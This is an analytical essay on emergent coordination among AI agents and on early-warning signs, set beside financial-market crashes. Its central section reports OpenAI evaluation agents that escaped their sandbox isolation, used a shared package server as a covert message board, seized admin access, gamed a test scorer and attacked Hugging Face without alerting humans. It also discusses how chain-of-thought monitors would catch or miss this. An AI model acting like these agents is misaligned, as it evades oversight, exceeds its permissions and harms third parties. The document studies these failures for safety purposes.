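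De Marzo and colleagues then built a simulation with only these ingredients. Each agent creates a new page with probability 0.26, the rate in the real data, and otherwise picks a line at random from the last 100 edits. Every edit puts its page back at the top of the feed, where the next agent is more likely to pick it. These rules are enough to concentrate many agents on a few pages, even though the simulation includes nothing about a page's subject or usefulness.

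| Usernames that met on a page | Share of pages, observed | Share of pages, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The agents chose names in much the same way. They built each name from capitalised pieces, as in OpenAIResearchHelperMay08. The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces, but only 256 different ones. If a fifth of the last thirty names included "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. The popular pieces changed within days, from "Watcher" on 17 June to "Scout" on 20 June.

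In the simulation of names, each newcomer builds a name from three pieces, copying each from one of the last thirty names with probability 1 − ε and inventing it with probability ε. With ε = 0.07, the simulation produces 252 different pieces, and the most common one appears in 477 names, compared with 432 in reality. De Marzo and colleagues chose ε to match these two figures, so the agreement is weak evidence for the model. The model also reproduces how often agents used the pieces between the most common and the rarest, which is stronger evidence.

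For wording, they studied 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. The probability that an agent writes form A is

P(A | ρ) = μA + (1 − μA − μB)ρ

Here ρ is the share of form A among earlier uses on the page or, if the page has neither form, among the last thirty uses elsewhere. The term μA is the probability of writing A when only B is visible, and μB is the probability of writing B when only A is visible. Both come from the agents' own habits, and the remaining term is their response to what they could see.

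The agents had coined "R4" on the wiki. When only "#4" was visible, they still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, so μA is 0.05. For coined terms, the two habit terms add up to 0.09 on average. If that average holds for this pair, μB is 0.04 and

P(R4 | ρ) = 0.05 + 0.91ρ

Capital letters are a typing habit that the model brings with it. When only "confirmed" was visible, agents still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. The average total for typing habits is 0.28, which makes μB 0.14 and

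P(CONFIRMED | ρ) = 0.14 + 0.72ρ

Suppose everyone on a page has written "#4". The chance that the next ten writers all do the same is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If everyone has written "confirmed" instead, the chance is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%. The first writer therefore has much more influence over a coined term than over a typing habit. De Marzo and colleagues see a safety risk in this, because an outsider could plant a procedure or a false answer by writing on a page before the next agents arrive.

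The formula also separates correlated behaviour from coordination. The μ terms measure the habits that copies of one model share, while the coefficient of ρ measures how strongly their writing follows what other agents have left behind.

When the text on a page disagreed with recent usage elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time. As a result, the wiki's pages each became fairly consistent but differed from one another. The simulation reproduced this pattern, but it has two free parameters for each of the 17 pairs, fitted to the same record it is supposed to explain. According to the paper's abstract, each model has only one free parameter.

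Usernames are also an imperfect proxy for agents, because a run could rename itself and several runs sometimes used the same generic name. Nobody logged what the agents read, so the study can relate their writing only to what was visible. Runs of the same task also arrived at about the same time. An agent with a question about cashiers would look for a page about cashiers, and the feed might be full of them because other runs were working on the same question. Some of the apparent copying in the choice of pages could therefore come from the shared task. To separate copying from the effect of a shared task, researchers would have to control what the agents saw.

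### Conventions in the laboratory

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) shows that a group of agents can form a shared convention through repeated interactions in pairs. The experiment drew pairs at random from groups of 24 to 200 agents and had each agent pick a name from a short list. Agents gained points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only the results of its own recent rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. Even so, the whole group usually settled on one name. Some names won much more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference for them, so testing one agent would not have predicted the outcome. A minority that always used a different name could overturn an established convention, although the size it needed varied widely between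 models.

These agents earned points for matching. The experiment with a thousand agents that Öz describes, in which they came to agree on one of two meaningless options, offered no such reward. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this kind of behaviour in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (2026). They found that an agent's probability of choosing an option is close to

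P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where m is the majority's lead, from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the agent follows it. If β is above 1, a small accidental lead tends to grow until nearly everyone agrees, and if it is below 1, the group stays divided. For example, a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2, and with β = 2 the next agent joins the majority with a probability of about 69%. An agent that copied in proportion would join it 60% of the time. β fell as groups grew, but with the most capable models it stayed high enough for a thousand agents to reach consensus.

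The agents in this experiment saw everyone's choices, while the wiki's agents saw only one page and a short feed. The wiki's agents also copied what they saw roughly in proportion to how common it was. This helps explain why they produced many local conventions but no single one for the whole site. Later experiments that De Marzo and colleagues cite found that conformity can lead a group to adopt a position that each member would reject alone.

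Agents don't always follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat a herding experiment that economists had earlier run with finance professionals. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. The language models relied more on their own hints than the professionals had, and followed the market less. Conformity is easiest to produce when an agent has no information of its own, as with two meaningless options or a newly invented label.

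A group of agents can also divide over what to do. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes a swarm of agents that Google DeepMind set to work on maths problems. Agents in the swarm responded to cheating with counter-cheating.

### A social network with little cooperation

On Moltbook, agents can post, comment and vote in public, so they had a communication channel from the start. De Marzo and Garcia's *Collective behavior of AI agents* (2026) analysed about 369,000 posts and 3 million comments by some 46,000 active agents. In many ways, the overall activity resembled that of a human forum. A few posts received most of the attention, and interest in each post faded with time. But agents can produce such patterns by simply copying whatever is visible, as the wiki simulation shows, so the patterns are poor evidence that agents are working together.

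*Molt Dynamics* (2026) looked more directly for cooperation among roughly 90,000 active agents over three weeks and identified 164 events in which several agents seemed to work on a problem together. Only 6.7% of these succeeded, and the results were worse than those of comparable agents working alone. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents on the site barely adapted to those they interacted with.

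People were probably behind some of the activity that looked spontaneous on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish human prompting from independent activity, since agents running on their own tended to return to the site at regular intervals, while people prompted theirs irregularly. None of the viral episodes it traced had clearly begun with an agent acting on its own. Anyone who used Moltbook's size to measure coordination would have greatly overestimated how much there was.

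### When agents respond alike

On the evening of 18 June, 753 usernames on the German wikis posted links to a government data set. They had no test rounds, no deadlines and no cohort to help, so De Marzo and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. They may have been copying one another, or they may have independently found the same way to carry out the same instructions.

The second explanation is plausible because language models often give similar answers even to open questions. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Although no model could see what the others had written, most of the answers were variations on "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

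Hansen and Lee's result suggests that something similar could happen when many agents receive the same warning. Agents that trust their own information are less likely to imitate one another, but if they all receive the same information, they will tend to move in the same direction. Suppose that a warning about a bank gives each of *n* = 1,000 agents a probability *p* = 0.1 of withdrawing its owner's money, and that the correlation between any two agents' decisions is *r*. The number of withdrawals then has a variance of

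*n p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If the agents decide independently, *r* is 0 and the standard deviation is about 9.5, so the number of withdrawals will nearly always be between 80 and 120. If *r* is 0.3, the average is still 100 but the standard deviation is about 165. Most warnings would cause few withdrawals and an occasional one would cause several hundred, even though no agent influenced another. Testing agents one at a time would show the same 10% withdrawal rate in both cases.

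### Conditions that favour coordination

Agents need more than a place to write before they start coordinating, as Moltbook and Wikimedia's note-taking tool both illustrate. On the German wikis, an agent had about a minute to answer a question, and could find the answer beforehand in another agent's note. Most agents on Moltbook had no comparable use for one another's posts. Coordination therefore seems most likely where many agents work on overlapping tasks at slightly different times, so that one has already finished what another is about to start.

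Coordination also starts more easily when the shared space lasts longer than the agents' visits. The median username on the wikis was active for two hours, and an agent remembered nothing after its run, but the median page survived for about fifteen days before the moderator deleted it. Each new cohort could therefore continue from what the last one had left. The feed directed newcomers to the same few pages. Because the agents presumably ran on the same or closely related models, they could easily follow each other's notes.

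These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one condition. A useful experiment would give copies of the same model the same staggered tasks and vary only whether they could see a list of recent edits. The conditions are also common in ordinary workplaces. A company creates most of them unintentionally when it gives many copies of one model similar jobs, a shared folder and a list of recently changed files.

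## Who could see the OpenAI agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face?

OpenAI's package server met most of these conditions in the summer of 2026. Thousands of copies of a few models used it, many had similar tasks, and files stayed on it after the agents that wrote them had finished. Agents turned it into a message board twice, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the second board. OpenAI trained these agents, set their tasks and ran the server, so it held nearly all the evidence. If its staff missed the boards, it wasn't because the records were spread across many organizations.

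### The first board

The server ran Artifactory, a program from the company JFrog. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them apart from one another and, for many tasks, off the internet. They needed the server to install software, so OpenAI gave them a shared login, which also let them write files.

Agents wrote their first file to the message board on 20 April, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 12 May, an agent in training could not find a protein data file it needed for its task, so it left a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. In its chain of thought, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent judged that this was unlikely to work. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own.

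By 26 May, agents had got the server to fetch web pages for them, partly by using tips from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told, and the board stayed up. On 11 June, according to Willison's timeline of the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI began training the highly persistent model that later led the attack. If someone had removed the board between the sighting and the start of that training, the model would have had less opportunity to learn that such boards were useful.

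A security tool raised an alert on 27 June because something in the research environment was scanning the network for open ports. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a string of text as proof. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents had taken administrator control of the server the evening before, but OpenAI mentions evidence of this only in its account of the next investigation.

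That investigation began after heavy traffic from the agents made the server unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, staff noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July they had a rebuilt server running without the shared login or the flaw that had given agents control. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

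Early press accounts suggested that OpenAI knew about the board and acted against it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cleared the board and believed the problem was fixed. According to OpenAI's later account, the rebuild deleted the board as a side effect, and the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed. This account is easier to believe because it is more detailed and less flattering to the company. It also fits the repairs, which restricted access to the server but did not address communication between agents. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents found another way to leave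 messages two days later.

### The second board

On 8 July, agents discovered that they could create folders on the rebuilt server without logging in, and they wrote messages as folder names. The fullest account of what followed comes from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the main board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

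In the message board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board, looking for ideas for a task it had decided was impossible. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work. During its active periods, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that could be traced back to it. Agents also agreed on words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid overwriting one another's work, although they sometimes ignored these signals.

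Most of this effort went into fooling the test's automated scorer. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the text that counted as proof for any task. But they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

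The message board was not well hidden. The agents began their messages with "zz", apparently because the folder was usually listed in reverse alphabetical order, so anyone who opened it would have seen the messages first. By the evening of 9 July, an agent was complaining that the listing had reached 14 megabytes. When OpenAI copied the folder on 20 July, it held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of these were messages or pieces of files that agents were sharing. Wijk and colleagues estimated that fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use of a package server.

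The agents could also have told a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, but none that tried. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. A few refused to take part, but they objected only in their own reasoning or on the board.

These findings are about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which left out the events of May and the company's own detection and response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they caught several errors in its work. OpenAI is the only detailed source on what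 its staff saw and when.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving the package server's credentials. By then, agents had moved on to attacking OpenAI's own systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

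As at Hixon, two organisations each had part of the evidence. They put it together within hours of comparing it, but this was seven days after the attack had ended. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate. That is a fair description of the monitoring of the second board, but monitoring of the first had produced a correct alert.

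### How much warning each sign gave

Calculating a lead time requires a definite moment of harm to count back from. The natural choice is 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when an agent first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. The first message came 59 days and about 11½ hours earlier, at 17:06 on 12 May. The other lead times are calculated the same way.

| Sign | Date | Time before the breach | Who is known to have noticed |
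|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave a file on the server | 20 April | 82 days | Nobody |
| First message to other agents | 12 May | 59 days | Nobody |
| Board activity and forbidden internet access | About 26 May | 45 days | An internal team |
| Network scan, traced to agents using the board | 27 June | 13 to 14 days | On-call responders |
| Server outage | 4 July | 6 days | Engineers and security responders |
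| First message on the second board | 8 July | 2½ days | Nobody |
| Hugging Face logins posted on the board | 10 July | 19 hours | Nobody |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July | 5 days after | Hugging Face |
| Alert about server credentials | 19 July | 8 days after | OpenAI's security staff |

The sighting in late May is a better candidate for the first usable sign than the stray file on a package server in April, because people with access to the evidence recognised what it was and had more than six weeks to act. The file would have meant little to anyone in April, and it looks like a warning only in hindsight. A stricter reader might choose 27 June, with about two weeks left to act, because by then responders had connected the board to a particular evaluation and knew that agents were using the server to reach other systems.

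On 19 July, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. That gives an idea of how much time OpenAI needed to respond. Every sign in the table that came before the breach, including the stolen logins, left OpenAI more time than that.

All these warning times are shorter if an earlier event counts as the first harm. By 08:30 on 9 July, agents had run code in a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting. The first message on the second board came only about 16 hours before then. Agents in another research run had used exposed logins to write to Hugging Face on 26 May. The internal team's sighting came at about the same time, so it gave no useful warning if that counts as the first harm.

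### Conditions that OpenAI could have checked

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

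The pattern had appeared before. The agent that left a file on the server on 8 May had a spreadsheet task that depended on web links it could not open, and the agent that wrote the first message was missing a file. On the German wikis, the agents' tasks were possible but had severe time limits. OpenAI could have identified the 198 tasks from past results before it launched the July runs, without reading any messages. This would have shown monitors which tasks to watch, though it would not have predicted a message board, since most agents with impossible tasks presumably fail without starting one.

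OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part in the message board. It sees this as a downside of persistence, because agents that rarely gave up turned to less acceptable methods over time. Part of the effect could also be exposure, since an agent that runs for days has more chances to find the board than one that stops after an hour, even if both would react to it in the same way. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how agents with different reasoning limits behave after they have all seen the board.

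The third condition developed during training. OpenAI reviewed the chain of thought from one of the training runs that produced the persistent model and measured how often agents communicated without permission. The overall rate stayed fairly flat, so counting unauthorised messages would not have revealed the sharp rise in serious cases, such as sharing data with agents on other tasks. OpenAI believes the habit carried over from training in which agents had an official tool for working together and got better results by using it. That is plausible, because the company had trained this model for both persistence and collaboration, but the explanation comes from a review after the event, and OpenAI reports no experiment testing it.

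### Seen, but by whom?

Two groups of OpenAI's staff saw the first board before it led to any attack on Hugging Face. There is no evidence that anyone saw the second board before the attack. OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it did not run those monitors on these evaluations. Perrow's operators were watching their instruments, but nobody appears to have been watching the folder that held these messages, whose ordinary contents had almost disappeared. Perrow's point about speed does apply to the attack. Agents went from reading internal data to running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers in under twelve hours, so people who waited for the breach would have had little time to contain it.

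The record fits Star and Ruhleder's relational account much better. One team knew about the board in May and the on-call responders knew in June, but the leaders handling the outage in July did not. This happened even though OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the operator of the shared service. OpenAI says the behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, an explanation that resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy. OpenAI has not published any ticket or message from May that would show whether the team tried to pass the news on.

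On 27 June, responders with the authority to recommend stopping the run saw the board and advised against stopping it. Agents taking a hacking test will do things that look like hacking, so a network scan might have seemed routine. Their response to the board is harder to excuse, because OpenAI intended these agents to work separately and the responders had found them cooperating and reaching beyond the server. It is unclear whether the responders knew that the agents were meant to be isolated, or why they gave that advice. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have". The second wording is closer to an admission of misjudgement, although OpenAI wrote both with hindsight.

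The outage may then have acted as a decoy, like the slurry at Aberfan, by giving responders a compromised server with a security flaw they could repair. Their repair blocked later attempts to regain administrator access for several days, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a shared place to write. The evidence for the normalisation of deviance is weaker, because the published record contains only one clear decision to carry on.

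Agents could also use the board to do harm without breaking anything. The server worked for more than seven weeks after the first message, and it was running normally when agents used it to plan the attack on Hugging Face. Neither the 27 June alert nor the 19 July alert came from a service failure. The one outage led people to examine the server closely, but the leaders in charge still did not learn of the board.

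### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI states that the chain-of-thought monitoring it was using by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the breach of Hugging Face. There are good reasons to take this seriously. The agents reasoned openly about what they had found, and one called the folder a "covert mailbox among agents". There were also many of them. Suppose a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each agent that posted. The probability of missing all 53 that posted in the first three hours would be

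0.9⁵³ ≈ 0.004

or less than half of one per cent. In practice the risk would be higher, because copies of one model reason alike and a monitor that misses one of them may miss the others for the same reason.

In another case, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours later. Rein (2026) cites this case in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* and notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. But he warns that monitoring helps only if the agents cannot interfere with it.

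The main weakness of the claim is that OpenAI reviewed the old transcripts knowing what had happened, with a monitor it had adjusted to catch more of the behaviour seen in this incident. A monitor adjusted in this way should do well on the same incident, so this is another form of Fischhoff's hindsight problem. It would be better to fix the monitor's settings and then test it on incidents that its designers had not seen, mixed with runs in which nothing went wrong.

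OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. If 20,000 agents were running and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 500, staff would receive 40 false alerts. They might handle that easily once, but not every day. In three weeks of outside testing, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several new weaknesses, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, but they examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their results don't cover the later changes.

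Even if OpenAI is right about the timing, the alert might have come too late for Modal's customer, whose sandbox the agents entered about 44 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff would also have had to act on it. On 27 June, the right people received an alert and correctly identified the board, but the run continued. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule might have helped more in June than a better monitor.

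OpenAI had switched off or left out the safeguards on its public products for these evaluations. It separately reports that its classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this, but they also thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. This is weak evidence that the classifiers could detect coordination. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so a classifier that flags hacking would also flag agents doing exactly what OpenAI had asked, which is why OpenAI turned the classifiers off.

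Its other results are more relevant. In preliminary experiments, a second model reviewing risky actions before an agent took them would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each transcript tested. With the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, the model's tendency to attack systems outside its task fell by a factor of more than 100. A proportional fall in the number of attackers would have left about seven of the 700. The true effect could be larger, because many agents joined only after seeing others do so. But a few attackers might still have been enough, because a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face logins and posted them for the rest.

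Both boards arose in training and evaluation runs, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products. The incident therefore provides no estimate of how often such boards would arise among agents working for customers. Those agents would usually have more safeguards, but the evidence, which OpenAI had in one place, would be harder to assemble because it would be divided among the developer, its customers and whoever ran the shared server.

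## What could be seen before trading algorithms failed together?

OpenAI is the main source on its own failure to stop its agents. Failures in financial markets leave a more independent record, because exchanges store every order and regulators can demand to know who placed it. Trading algorithms, programs that decide when to place, change or cancel orders, are mostly far simpler than AI agents. But they have been reacting to one another's prices for decades, usually without any contact between their owners, and several of the resulting failures were bad enough that someone reconstructed them in detail.

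### Funds that held the same shares

In August 2007, a group of hedge funds that relied on quantitative models lost money in the same few days. Their portfolios were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and bet an equal amount on others falling, so a move in the whole market should have made little difference. On 7 and 8 August they lost heavily even though the market rose. By the following week, newspapers had reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month at some of the industry's most consistent funds.

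Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to any fund's records. They built a stand-in portfolio from share prices and calculated what it would have earned each day. Its holding of each share was

wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ) / N

where Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day, Rₘ is the average return of all the shares and N is their number. A share that beat the average gets a negative weight, which is a bet that it will fall, and a share that lagged gets a positive one. With $8 of positions for every $1 of capital, this portfolio lost 4.64% on Tuesday, 11.33% on Wednesday and 11.43% on Thursday, then gained 23.67% on Friday. An owner who did nothing would have finished the week with

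0.9536 × 0.8867 × 0.8857 × 1.2367 ≈ 0.926

of the starting capital, a loss of about 7%. An owner who sold everything on Thursday evening would have lost 25%.

Khandani and Lo took Friday's rebound as evidence that the strategies still worked. They inferred that one or more large funds had closed their positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Other funds held similar portfolios because they had studied the same historical data and often used the same commercial risk software. This was correlated behaviour until borrowing turned it into coordination through traces. Suppose a fund with $100 of capital and $800 of positions loses $25. At the same ratio, the remaining $75 supports only $600 of positions, so the fund has to close about $200 of them. Its trades then move prices against every other fund with similar holdings. Khandani and Lo call the funds' attempts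 to cut risk "unintentionally coordinated".

Funds that share a strategy can lose money together almost regardless of how good the strategy is. In one hypothetical example, a set of funds all buy shares with odd identification numbers and bet against shares with even ones. If one large fund closes its positions, all the others lose money.

Each fund knew what it owned but not how many other funds owned the same assets. Some signs that funds were becoming more alike were public. For example, the correlation between indexes of multi-strategy funds and emerging-market funds rose from 7% in 1994–2000 to 52% in 2001–2007. This suggested that trouble could spread more easily, but not when, and Khandani and Lo calculated the correlation after the losses. A bank that lent to several funds could have compared their holdings, though it would have owed each fund confidentiality.

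The most specific sign was a 45-minute burst of similar selling on the morning of 1 August, five days before the main wave began. Khandani and Lo (2011) identified it using simulations based on transaction data, in a second paper also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*. They had drafted their first explanation by 20 September 2007, about six weeks after the losses, but did not circulate the finding about 1 August until November 2008. They remarked that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but those people had good commercial reasons not to publish it.

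### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US trading in shares and futures, traced the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Their account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, begins at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares. The company used an algorithm set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

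High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of these sales. They soon held as much as they wanted and began selling to one another. According to the regulators' final report, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period, almost half of the total volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling algorithm based its pace on trading volume, so this trading could speed it up. If traders passing contracts among themselves raised volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the algorithm would raise its sales target from 900 to 2,700, although no new buyer had appeared.

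By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. A safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and its price steadied and started to recover. But many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

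Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account that traded the contract that day and on the three days before. They sorted the accounts by their behavior earlier in the week and compared their trading second by second. The relationship between price changes and high-frequency traders' purchases was the same during the crash as before it. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a 75,000-contract order. A supervisor watching each high-frequency firm for a change in its usual pattern would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

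Anyone who bought the exchange's data could see that the market was becoming fragile. According to the final report, the supply of buy orders had fallen by more than half by 2:30. But the data didn't name the traders, so no one could use it to tell one large seller from many small ones. The seller knew its own plan but not how little the other firms were willing to hold. A large order alone was also a poor warning. Within the previous year, the same company had carried out a similar programme without a crash, taking more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, partly by hand.

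Regulators had to request much of the missing information after the crash. The CFTC (2010) told Congress that, soon after the market closed, its staff wrote to the ten traders with the largest positions. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC gathered data on 19 billion traded shares and on quotes for more than 7,800 securities. The first report came out after 12 days and listed six working hypotheses. It found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, according to Compliance Week. Schapiro and Gensler (2010) announced the final report on 1 October, almost five months after the crash.

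The argument continued after that report. Waddell & Reed, which the press identified as the seller, denied having disrupted the market. CME Group, which owns the exchange, replied that the orders were legitimate and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume, and that market sentiment had turned well before they arrived. The data company Nanex argued that the seller had waited for buyers to come to it, but the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that about half of its orders traded immediately at the available price.

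In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them. The official report of 2010 had not mentioned him, although his large sell orders were in the exchange's records. How much those orders contributed to the crash is still disputed. Sarao deceived other traders deliberately, so his part was not emergent coordination, but its late discovery shows that investigators can miss manipulation even when they have the data.

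Researchers also dispute whether anyone could have predicted the crash. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara reported that a measure of one-sided trading reached abnormal levels in the hours before the crash. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko later found that the measure peaked only afterward and was a poor guide to volatility in general.

### Ninety-seven emails

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 is a useful contrast because it began with a mistake inside one firm, which held all the relevant evidence. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In late July, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still had a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that told the program when an order was complete,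 and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards.

Orders meant for the new software activated the old software on the eighth server. That server received 212 customer orders and kept trading after it had filled them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that it made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and that Knight lost more than $460 million.

The first warning had come at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened. Some orders for early trading had run into the same installation fault, and an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them. The SEC called them a potential opportunity to fix the fault in time, which seems fair, since they named the program responsible. But the SEC did not state in its order how many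 similar emails arrived on ordinary days, so it is hard to judge how noticeable these were.

Once the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, gave no automatic alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, technicians removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too. A check that compared incoming orders with outgoing orders could have exposed the fault almost immediately.

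Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that weakness without asking whether its other systems could send orders by mistake. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement over the 2012 failure more than 14 months after it happened. The case was the agency's first under a rule that requires brokers to have controls on orders before they reach the market.

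### Twelve minutes without a clear cause

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government debt fell from 2.02% to 1.86% in just over six minutes, then rose back to 1.99% in the next five. Its range over the whole day was 0.37 percentage points. Only three days since 1998 had had a wider range, all after important policy news. The only notable news that morning was a weak retail sales figure, published an hour before the swing, which would normally have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points.

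The U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies obtained records that identified the firms behind each order. They compared that morning with 16 other days, four of them volatile, which gave them some protection against hindsight. For example, some firms had traded with themselves during the swing, but this also happened on other days. The agencies found no unusually large trade that could explain the movement. The futures exchange's computers had slowed just before the swing began, as traders cancelled many orders, but the agencies could not establish a causal link.

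The clearest change beforehand was a sharp fall in market depth, the quantity of orders waiting to be filled, in the hour after the retail figure came out. In the 15 minutes that included the swing, depth for the ten-year security was about a fifth of its usual level for that time of day. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time offered little or nothing for sale. Automated trading firms kept their gaps narrow but cut the quantities they offered, which a monitor that followed only their prices would have missed.

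Trading never stopped, and the platforms did not cancel any trades. The agencies named several conditions that probably contributed, but no single cause. Their report took nine months, partly because responsibility for the market was split. The CFTC oversaw futures, while the Treasury, the SEC and banking regulators had different duties for the debt itself. The agencies acknowledged that any one regulator could often see only part of the market.

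### Crashes that lasted less than two seconds

Neil Johnson and colleagues searched for much smaller failures in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). They counted a crash or spike when a share price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 of these events between January 2006 and February 2011. They argued that the shortest ones followed a different pattern because people could not react in time, leaving algorithms to trade among themselves. The events became more common around the 2008 financial crisis, especially in bank shares.

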